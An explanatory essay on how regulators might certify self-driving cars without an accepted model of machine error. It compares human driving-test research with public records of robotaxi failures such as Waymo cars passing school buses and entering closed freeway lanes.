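# Certifying self-driving cars without an accepted model of machine error

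## What does it mean to certify a machine driver without a model of its errors?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle, within stated conditions and with no human driver supervising. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency count reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. To certify an ADS is to declare formally that it meets a safety requirement. A human driver gets the equivalent declaration after showing some knowledge of the rules and completing a short drive with an examiner. People still disagree about what a machine driver should have to show, largely because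 nobody knows how much to infer from a good drive by a machine.

### The system and its operating conditions

Engineers and lawmakers take much of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International that divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The standard defines the driving task as everything a driver does in real time: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include deciding where to go and when.

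At Levels 1 and 2 the system performs only part of this, and a human must supervise it and take over at any moment. A car that holds its lane and its distance while the driver watches is a driver-assistance car, however smoothly it drives. SAE calls a system an ADS only from Level 3 upwards, where it performs the entire task. At Level 3 the person in the car need not watch the road but must take over on request, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the system must handle failures without a human taking over. If a sensor fails in a city centre, for instance, the car might switch on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and summon help. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road that a human could manage.

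Assistance and automation differ in the role the designer gave the human, regardless of what the human actually does. Under SAE's scheme, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, puts this more plainly as "You're driving" up to Level 2 and "You're not driving" from Level 3. The distinction affects how to interpret a car's safety record as well as whom to blame for a crash. When a car with driver assistance covers a thousand miles without a crash, a person and a machine did it together, and the person may have corrected the machine several times.

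No ADS on the road today drives everywhere. Developers design each system for specific operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it can drive, and an authority may approve it for those conditions. Engineers call these the operational design domain. One system might drive only in dense motorway traffic, another only in a mapped city centre in good weather. Newly Possible describes a developer's statement of these conditions as a promise to the public about what the system can do.

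A self-driving vehicle's operating conditions are as much a part of what is certified as its sensors and code. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 proposal, the Carnegie Mellon University philosophers London and Danks give the example of a truck that carries packages from an airport to a handful of depots along controlled roads. If the same truck, with the same software, starts delivering to any address in the city, it will meet situations that its developers never had to consider for the depot route. London and Danks conclude that a regulator has to evaluate it again.

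### Who permits what

Governments already let dangerous machines and fallible people onto the road, and they have worked out different ways of doing it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards, and they must use "reasonable care" in doing so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues these standards, which cover brakes, lamps, tyres, seat belts and much else, and the law requires it to state each one in objective terms. According to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), NHTSA does not approve vehicle types or certify vehicles itself. Its official test procedures are for its own checks, and NHTSA (2020) restated its position that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that those procedures can be run on them.

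In the European Union and Japan, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority, or a technical service on its behalf, assesses the design against written specifications and issues a certificate for the type, and the manufacturer can then build any number of copies. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for American carmakers, calls this "verify-but-trust" and the American method "trust-but verify". These labels describe the order of events correctly. The two traditions differ so much that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted twice on the same text when it adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. One vote was under an agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, and the other was under an agreement without mutual acceptance, to which the United States, China and Canada belong.

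Rules for vehicles require a measured performance in a described situation, such as stopping within a given distance from a given speed. With a driving licence, the state instead permits a person to drive without specifying the situations they will face. An examiner checks that the candidate knows the rules of the road and can handle a simple course, then trusts the candidate's judgement for the rest, based on assumptions about how people learn and generalise.

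A self-driving car is a product with brakes and tyres, but it also makes the decisions that the state used to license a person to make. London and Danks observe that such a car would have to pass as both vehicle and driver, that the two approvals have always rested on different grounds, and that no regulatory system can assess a vehicle doing the human part of the work in vague or unknown situations. When Google asked how US federal standards applied to a car with no human controls, NHTSA (2016) replied that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The agency's chief counsel added, in a passage reproduced by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, that in Google's design this driver was "an item of motor vehicle equipment". Other such items, including brake hoses and brake fluid, have federal standards to meet, but there was none for judgement in traffic.

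London and Danks explain why writing a performance standard for an ADS is harder than it sounds. Such a standard presupposes a fixed situation in which the part must perform. For an engine module, the car's other components fix that situation. For cruise control, the driver does, by judging whether the road and traffic suit a steady speed. An ADS has to identify the situation itself and choose behaviour to match, so the tester has no fixed situation from which to start. London and Danks list seven resulting uncertainties, including whether the set of situations a vehicle will meet is closed or open-ended, whether the cues that identify a situation in one environment still identify it in another, and how quickly a vehicle recovers after misreading a situation. They argue that a standard in the style of a braking test assumes answers to these questions, though they do not claim that the questions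 are unanswerable.

European law partly separates vehicle approval from traffic regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of an automated driving system (ADS) as part of a vehicle type, and leaves each member state the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic.

### What a model of error contains

Whoever permits a driver or a machine makes a prediction about mistakes, and the quality of the prediction depends on what the permitting authority understands about how mistakes arise. A model of error is an account that supplies four things:

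1. the failure modes, meaning the distinct ways in which the driver or system goes wrong, such as not stopping for a school bus;
2. the situations that trigger each of them;
3. how often each occurs;
4. a rule of inference from tested to untested situations, which tells an examiner what success in one implies about another.

A little notation shows how much work the rule of inference does. Let $w_s$ be the share of all driving encounters that are of kind $s$, and $p_s$ the chance that the system fails in an encounter of that kind. The chance of failure in an encounter picked at random is then

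$$R = \sum_{s \in \text{tested}} w_s\,p_s \; + \; \sum_{s \in \text{untested}} w_s\,p_s .$$

Testing estimates $p_s$ only in the first sum. Suppose, generously, that the tested kinds of situation make up 99% of encounters and that the system never fails in them. The overall failure rate is then one in a hundred million encounters if the chance of failure in the remaining 1% is one in a million, but one in two hundred if that chance is one in two. The test results are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a rule that relates the untested values of $p_s$ to the tested ones. If the set of situations is open-ended, the shares $w_s$ are uncertain as well.

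A short list of braking tests is sufficient because engineers know how brake pads fail, what causes the failures, how fast they develop, and how to infer performance in untested conditions. The lining wears thin, or it overheats and loses its grip. Heat, load and distance cause these failures, and test rigs and workshop records show how fast they develop. Engineers use physics to infer performance at one speed from a test at another. A car at 80 km/h has 64% of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h, so a brake that can stop it from the higher speed can stop it from the lower one on the same road, and nobody has to test every speed in between.

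The model of human drivers' errors is rougher. People get tired, drink, look at their phones and misjudge the speed of oncoming cars. Crash statistics show roughly how often these lapses cause harm, and to whom. The rule of inference is mostly unwritten and consists of what everyone knows about other people. For example, an examiner who sees a candidate stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat assumes, without testing it, that the candidate would also stop for one in a red coat.

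That inference needs an argument when the driving system is a learned one. Engineers train much of such a system on examples instead of writing its rules, and it may not learn the distinctions a person would. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who works on automotive safety, illustrated this in 2016 in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Suppose engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The car may learn to recognise arms and legs, or it may learn to recognise orange shirts, and its behaviour on the test ground would be the same either way. If the training took place in summer and nobody wore a hat, the first pedestrian in a hat is an untested situation, though no human examiner would think of it as one.

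Both of Koopman's examples are imaginary, but the same article reports a real one, in which Google researchers found that an image-recognition network identified dumbbells only when an arm was attached. That network never drove a car, and developers today train on far more varied data than a few volunteers in orange shirts. More data makes any particular confusion of this sort less likely, but it doesn't give the examiner a list of those that remain or a way to tell which successes might conceal them.

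Such a confusion can happen without anything breaking. The European Commission's regulation separates functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection, low sun in a camera, fog, or foreseeable misuse by a passenger. Engineers have long experience with malfunctions, because parts wear and break in ways they can study one at a time. A system that mistakes a person in a hat for something else may be working exactly as its training left it, and an inspection for faults would find none.

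London and Danks asked developers for something close to a model of error. They proposed that early testing should produce models that record the conditions in which a system has been tried and predict which changes in its surroundings will degrade it. They also wanted developers to measure how often vehicles on real roads meet situations that the models did not predict, because they expected those situations to correlate with failures. The proposal left open whether anyone could build such models for a system meant to drive across a whole city.

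### Records and internals

Developers and regulators have plenty of data on machine error but no accepted model of it. The European rules oblige manufacturers to report on how an approved ADS performs in service. A long enough record supplies the modes, triggers and frequencies of past failures in the places where they happened, but it may reveal nothing about a street that no vehicle in the fleet has driven. London and Danks make a similar point about clean records, calling the claim that a vehicle has gone two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" to a regulator unless it comes with details of where and in what conditions the vehicle drove them. By contrast, an engineer can predict a good deal about a brake pad in a new size from its material and load, even though it has no record.

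Access to a self-driving car's software does not by itself yield a rule for inferring how the car will behave, though people also commonly blame the difficulty on the software being a black box. Koopman used that phrase himself, and said that anyone who looks inside a trained model finds only "statistical numbers". A developer can inspect every number in its own system and still be unable to say what the car will do when it first encounters a hat. Examiners cannot see inside a candidate's head either, but they can license people because they have a workable idea of how people behave. Better methods of reading a model's numbers might one day yield a rule of inference, which would be a good reason to pursue them. Commercial secrecy is a separate and easier problem, since an independent assessor can sign a confidentiality agreement. Koopman noted that assessors in aviation do this.

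A self-driving system could be safer than any human driver even if nobody could yet show it from tests, so none of this implies that self-driving cars are dangerous.

The European Commission treats a risk as unreasonable if it is greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarised the new UN rules in draft, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Both requirements concern driving the system has yet to do, but all the evidence comes from driving it has already done, on roads, on test tracks or in simulation. Engineers can use physics to predict from tests how a brake will perform, and an examiner can use a shared understanding of people to predict, more roughly, how a learner will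 drive. What evidence can justify permission for a machine driver when there is no accepted rule for predicting its behaviour in untested situations from its behaviour in tested ones?

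## Why is a short road test thought enough for a human driver?

In the British practical driving test, an examiner picks one of several set routes and watches for faults in 48 categories. One serious or dangerous fault means failure, and so do more than 15 lesser ones, according to the account that Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests*, gave in 2001. A candidate who passes may then drive alone for decades, at night, in snow, in cities they have never visited. The examiner can take a simple course as sufficient evidence for any real road, an assumption that London and Danks point out, because the drive is only one part of the inference, which runs roughly as follows:

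1. The candidate drove well on a sample of driving tasks.
2. People who manage those tasks usually manage related ones.
3. People perceive the world in similar ways, fear injury, and can usually tell when they are confused.
4. The typical failures of human drivers (inexperience, fatigue, drink, distraction) are familiar, and the law contains them with age limits, probation and penalties.

So the candidate will probably drive acceptably in places the test didn't cover. Only the first premise comes from the drive. The others are general beliefs about people that the examiner held before the test.

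Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that we trust new drivers because they passed the test and because they are human. People are predictable enough for an examiner to extrapolate from an hour's driving, and when failing eyesight or alcohol makes someone less predictable, the law restricts their driving. Gavran compares this to computer programming, where a few tests reassure a reviewer about a human programmer's code because the reviewer knows what mistakes programmers tend to make.

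### The same premises with a machine driving

Gavran thinks current AI systems would pass the exam easily, so the first premise seems true. But the sample of driving in the exam may be misleading for a car in a way it rarely is for a person. A developer could map every route from a test centre and rehearse them in simulation until the car drove each one perfectly. Learners also practise on the test routes, but what they learn at one roundabout helps them at others.

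That kind of transfer is harder to assume for a machine. Someone who brakes for trucks will also brake for a truck lying on its side, even though the road test doesn't include one. Gavran links to a video of a car driving into an overturned white truck. Gavran calls the car autonomous but does not identify the system or say whether a person was supervising it, so the video only illustrates how the second premise could be false and is not evidence of how often an ADS fails.

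A short road test relies on the assumption that human drivers can perceive danger and fear it, even in the many situations that no exam includes. A driver who runs into thick smoke slows down because they know they cannot see and do not want to be hurt. A machine slows down only if its developers gave it, by rule or by training, a way to detect the smoke or its own uncertainty and respond appropriately. If its software classifies the smoke as open road with high confidence, it has no separate sense of danger to make it brake. Koopman wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems were especially bad at detecting that they did not know what was going on. Developers have had ten years to work on that problem, but an examiner cannot tell from a clean drive along a test route whether they have succeeded.

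Self-driving cars avoid several human failures, such as driving while drunk, tired or texting, but the legal remedies are poorly suited to the failures that remain. Auto Express' *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK* (2026) explains that in the United Kingdom, six penalty points disqualify anyone who has held a licence for less than two years. This rule takes one risky person off the road. But if a robotaxi runs a red light because of a software flaw, every vehicle with that software is liable to do the same in the same situation, and disqualifying one car would leave the flaw in all the others.

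### Koopman's missing half

Koopman argued that passing a road test is only half of what a person needs to get a licence, and that the other half is "being 16". A 12-year-old who drives superbly can't get a licence, and Koopman knew of no US state where the child could even get a learner's permit to drive with an adult in the next seat. He was replying to people who argued that a road test good enough for a 16-year-old should be good enough for a self-driving car.

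A driver's age stands in for maturity, by which Koopman meant noticing that something is wrong, keeping out of dangerous situations, bringing the car to a safe state after a failure, declining to drive when unfit, improvising, and allowing for other people's lapses. A driving test does not measure these things and was never meant to. Koopman accepted that a machine would not choose to drive drunk, but thought this did not show whether it would use good judgement when something unexpected happened.

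He proposed replacing "being 16" with evidence of rigorous engineering, such as conformity with ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles. A car would need that evidence before it received even the equivalent of a learner's permit. A crash during a test at the end of development can show that the software is unsafe, but a drive without a crash does not show that it is safe.

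Koopman argues more convincingly about what the road test leaves out than about what should make up for it in machines. Lawmakers can check a minimum driving age against the crash records of millions of teenagers, but he offered no comparable record linking engineering practice to a machine's judgement in traffic. Careful engineering also prevents malfunctions better than it prevents misreadings, such as mistaking smoke for open road. He did show that anyone who appeals to the human driving test has to find some counterpart to the maturity requirement.

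### How well the test measures people

Research suggests that the driving test gives inconsistent results. In November and December 1998, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory had 366 volunteer learners at 20 test centres take the test twice within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result until both drives were over. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (Baughan and Simpson, 1999) first reported the study. Baughan and Sexton found that 64% of the learners got the same result both times, while 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. If the two results had been unrelated, with the same pass rates, they would have matched about 52% of the time. Of the 137 people who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

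Differences between examiners probably explain little of this, because two examiners in the same car agree very closely on the outcome. Baughan and Sexton put most of it down to candidates who come forward when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. They illustrate the point with a simple model in which a candidate makes serious faults at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per test. The chance of a drive with no such fault is then $e^{-\lambda}$, and two tests give the same result with probability

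$$A(\lambda) = e^{-2\lambda} + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where the first term is the chance of passing twice and the second the chance of failing twice. A very good candidate ($\lambda = 0.1$) gets matching results 83% of the time and a poor one ($\lambda = 3$) 90% of the time. Between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ the figure is barely above half. The same formula implies that a candidate who averages one serious fault per drive passes 37% of the time, and has a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without having improved at all.

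In *The reliability of driver performance*, Jones found only modest agreement when novices repeated a University of Southern California driving test after two weeks, but extremely high agreement when drivers repeated it after half an hour. Jones suspected that the novices had learned something between tests. Some of the disagreement in the British results may likewise reflect real changes in the learner from day to day, as well as luck on each drive.

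Skill at one driving task also predicts skill at others less well than most people would guess. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy had 30 people who had held a full licence for at least a year drive for half an hour in Ireland while an expert assessor scored them under the state test's rules. Slightly over half would have failed. Faults in one category, such as the use of mirrors, were a poor guide to faults in another, such as overtaking. Five of 36 correlations between categories were statistically significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of comparisons. They conclude that driving consists of many largely separate tasks.

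Thirty drivers are too few to rule out modest links, since a correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. Some drivers were also worse overall, as those who committed a dangerous fault averaged 31 serious faults each, against 17 for the rest. The assessor was scoring habits rather than the more basic ability to apply what was learned with one pedestrian to another in different clothes, which people do reliably.

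### From test results to crashes

Almost every study that compares test results with later crashes includes only drivers who eventually passed. Such a study can compare drivers who passed with few errors to those who passed with many, or drivers who passed quickly to those who took longer, but it cannot show how people who never passed would have driven.

Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents they reported from their first six months. The number of minor faults had no relation to accidents among men and only a weak one among women. Drivers with many faults drove less, and less often in the dark. After adjustment for mileage, age and night driving, more faults were associated with more accidents, which suggests that these drivers were less safe and were partly protecting themselves by driving less.

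Repeated failure is a clearer sign of crash risk. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) linked the licensing and crash records of young people in Ohio, starting from 136,643 applicants under 25. Each additional failed test was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more over the first year, after adjusting for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time spent with a permit. In New South Wales, *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) studied 20,822 young drivers. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed on their first attempt, with a wide margin of error (1.20 to 2.65).

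Groups that do better on the driving test are not always safer drivers. British men pass the practical test more often than women, but *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) notes that men have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving. *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (National Academies, 2025) describes American licensing exams as poor predictors of safety. In its trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State, the skills exam had limited predictive value, though some items were useful. Trouble with lane control and speed at intersections was associated with a 29% higher likelihood of being a high-risk driver.

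Improving the test has not obviously helped either. Helman, Wallbank and colleagues (2018), in *Transforming the practical driving test*, assigned British learners to the existing test or to a new one designed to encourage more varied practice. Among more than 2,500 people who passed, the new test made no difference to collision risk.

Baughan and Sexton offer a reason to keep a short road test even if its results are unreliable. They see its main function as making people practise before they drive alone. Britain did not require learners to take any set amount of training, and most people who fail practise more and try again. The test could still serve this purpose if its results for actual candidates were close to random, as long as it reliably failed anyone who took it far too early. It would put much less pressure on a developer to keep improving a machine that can already pass but is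 not ready for the rest of the city.

### The first months alone

New drivers crash most often just after they pass the road test. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) reports that crashes are rare during supervised practice, jump when novices first drive alone, and then fall fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles. Steering, braking and turning take about six hours to learn, but judging other people's speed and intentions takes far longer, and a supervising parent can hide a novice's poor judgement by choosing easy roads. Walshe and colleagues' figures for Ohio work out to about 15 police-reported crashes a month per 1,000 new drivers in the first two months, and about 11 a month over the next ten. The novices followed in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) described changes in their skill,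 their appetite for thrills and how they felt about being a driver.

Many governments respond with graduated licensing, which lengthens the learning period and then restricts new drivers for a time, usually by limiting night driving and young passengers. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. On 1 October 2026, Northern Ireland became the first part of the United Kingdom to adopt one. Learners there must now spend six months on a set programme before the test, and drivers under 24 face limits on carrying young passengers at night for six months after passing. According to Auto Express' *Graduated driving licences to boost young driver safety in Northern Ireland*, the minister responsible, Liz Kimmins, said when announcing the scheme that licensing should produce drivers who are "safe, and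 not just technically competent", much the same distinction that Koopman had drawn for machines.

Simons-Morton and Ehsani call graduated licensing the only policy shown to make young novices safer, though the evidence is observational. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, lists a 1999 review that found no reduction in crashes across seven studies and a 2011 review that found fewer teenage crashes across 34 studies, none of them randomised trials. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* reports that single-vehicle crashes involving novices in Queensland fell by about 11.5% a year once a new scheme began. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that, after another law of 2007, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, but also by 15% among those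 aged 25 to 29. Part of the drop among the younger drivers therefore probably had other causes.

In Ohio, applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of instruction, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice, and must hold a permit for six months. None of these requirements apply from 18. Drivers who got their licence at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 in their first year, compared with 180 for those who got it at 18. After adjustment for neighbourhood and licensing history, the younger group's rate was still 19% lower. People who wait until 18 may differ in ways the records do not capture, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani say that nobody knows which part of graduated licensing produces the benefit. But the result suggests that "being 16", the second half of Koopman's formula, has less to do with age than with practice, supervision and restrictions.

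A period of restricted driving suits people because they improve with practice, as researchers have recorded many times. Software that doesn't learn as it drives gains nothing from such a period unless its developers change it, and the changed version is partly a new driver.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

A developer could fairly object that a machine's pass should count for at least as much as a learner's. Learners get licences by passing a road test that hardly predicts their crashes and whose result might well have been different two days later. Many experienced drivers would fail it. A machine may well be more consistent than a nervous 17-year-old.

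In the model of the test, a candidate who averages 0.1 serious faults per drive passes 90% of the time, and one who averages ten times as many passes 37% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better driver by less than 2.5. This is weak evidence, so anyone who confidently grants a licence after a pass must have been fairly confident beforehand. For a human candidate, that earlier confidence comes from everything else known about people and from the conditions surrounding the test.

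Wisconsin came close to testing whether the road exam makes new drivers safer. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the state began letting parents of 16- and 17-year-olds waive it. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Driving Skills Test Waiver* (2021) reports 48,100 waivers in the first year, about 85% of those eligible, and cites the transport department's finding of no significant difference in crashes or citations. The head of the state's motor vehicle division later told the public radio network WPR that 3.2% of teenagers with a waiver had crashed, compared with 3.9% of those who took the test. Parents had signed more than 144,000 waivers by the time the pilot ended in December 2023, and the Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2023) said it had found no negative effect on safety.

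The lower crash rate does not show that testing is useless, because parents chose who skipped the test and may have sent their weaker drivers to take it. The test also kept few people from eventually getting a license, since more than 98% of driver-education students in 2019 passed by their second attempt. Teenagers who skipped it still needed a driving course, months of supervised practice, a recent record free of traffic convictions and an adult willing to sign for them. A fact sheet from the Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2023) also lists a curfew from midnight to 5 a.m. and a limit of one passenger from outside the family for the first nine months. With these other requirements in place, Wisconsin could drop the road test without visible harm, but a machine that passes a road test has met only the requirement that the state dropped.

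The complaint is partly right. Ohio's new 18-year-old drivers have 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers in a year and the public tolerates it, so demanding a machine that never crashes would be a double standard. A fair comparison would be between the machine's crash rate and that of human drivers on similar roads, and the machine's might be lower. The beliefs that make a short test acceptable for people can be checked in the same way, because they are supported by the crash records of millions of drivers. A developer with comparable grounds for predicting its own system's mistakes could reasonably ask for an equally short test.

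## What is known about how self-driving cars fail?

Developers presumably know more about their systems' mistakes than they publish. Outsiders rely on crash reports, traffic citations, videos, and the recall reports that manufacturers in the United States must file about safety defects. The remedy in a robotaxi recall is usually new software, which the company sends to its whole fleet within days or weeks. Together, the public records now cover many failure modes and some of the situations that trigger them. They contain little data on how often these failures happen, and very little that would help anyone predict from one failure where the next will occur.

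### Sorting failures by the part at fault

An ADS works roughly as a chain of tasks. Perception software detects and classifies objects around the car, prediction software estimates what other road users will do next, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. In many systems, a stored map supplies lanes and signs, and a remote worker can answer questions about scenes the software cannot interpret. Someone also has to maintain the whole system as streets and vehicles change. The obvious way to classify a failure is by which of these tasks went wrong.

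Missy Cummings, an engineer and recent senior safety adviser at NHTSA, discussed failures in most of these links in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Several of her examples came from Cruise, a robotaxi company that was then Waymo's main rival. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, though that car was moving too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the intersection and the oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that had estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser measurements that located it correctly.

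Cummings treated the bus crash as a maintenance problem, because a model trained in a place with one kind of bus becomes outdated when the fleet encounters another. An engineer could as easily call it a perception failure, since the software misjudged the position of an object in plain view, or a design failure, since the software gave more weight to a guess than to a measurement. Each label suggests a different repair and different situations to worry about next.

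Some failures have no agreed place in the chain. Cummings described phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, as a failure mode that nobody had anticipated and whose cause was still unknown. Much of her evidence came from driver assistance systems, including 758 complaints that NHTSA had received by May 2022 about two Tesla models, so it is a poor guide to how often an ADS brakes this way. Her article is an expert's reading of selected crashes and complaints, and it does not count how often each kind of failure occurs. She concluded that the failure modes of these systems are "extremely hard to predict".

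Developers often explain in recall reports what their software did wrong. Waymo has filed several of these reports since 2024, and the one about school buses is unusually detailed.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report. The agency noted that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, and inferred that similar incidents had very likely happened already.

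Waymo's cars had also passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to look through video from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a problem. The district had found 19 violations by late November. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in one of them a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stay off the road when children were getting on and off buses, and *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would. The district said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into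 Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* that Waymo refused.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, improved how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus would sometimes compute that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would pass the bus to clear the road. The blocking feature itself had not changed and had not caused this problem before the release.

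Waymo's account of this failure is among the closest public documents to a model of error for a machine driver. In it, Waymo identified the failure mode, the trigger, the mechanism and the software release that introduced it. Its engineers found the mechanism in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The violations continued after the update, which suggests that the account was incomplete.

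Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses in Austin. On 1 December one passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded, the school district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The fleet received its 20th Austin citation of the school year for this. Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the fault it describes, the last of them on 14 November, so at least eight of the 20 had another cause or one Waymo had not yet established. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

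One of the later violations had a cause that the November update could not have fixed. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard came upon a school bus picking up students on a four-lane street in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, reconstructs what followed. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and its software then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

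In that case the car behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. But someone classifying the incident from the bus's video would have grouped it with the other Waymo cars that stopped and then went. Two cars can make the same visible mistake for unrelated reasons, and fixing one cause does not fix the other. There may be a third cause, since the software would not have needed a person's answer if it could reliably tell when a bus's signals were on. Waymo later told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions.

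On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked and what had caused the violations that followed it. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency knew about had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update.

Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the update sharply reduced their rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix and the period since is close to a year. Nobody outside the company can work out the rate without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requested that number and the criteria by which a remote worker may send a car past a bus. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation also depends on a camera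 and on someone reviewing the video, and Austin's drivers had noticed nothing in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo also says that its cars now do better around school buses than human drivers do. Human drivers set a low standard. In Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman discounts the company's claim of "material improvement", arguing that improving is easier for a system that starts out ten times worse than it needs to be. The two claims are compatible, because a system can improve a great deal, and even outperform human drivers, while its developer still doesn't know all the reasons it fails.

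### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The first recall over freeway construction followed in June 2026. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone on 11 April. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve its awareness of closures and its response to them.

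On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a ride that month in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then felt the car speed up.

The April measures were aimed at closures known in advance, but Waymo reported that in May the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The company suspended freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles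 in construction zones and enabled remote workers to help more. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed another recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes in what it called unusual circumstances, and it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times'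 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

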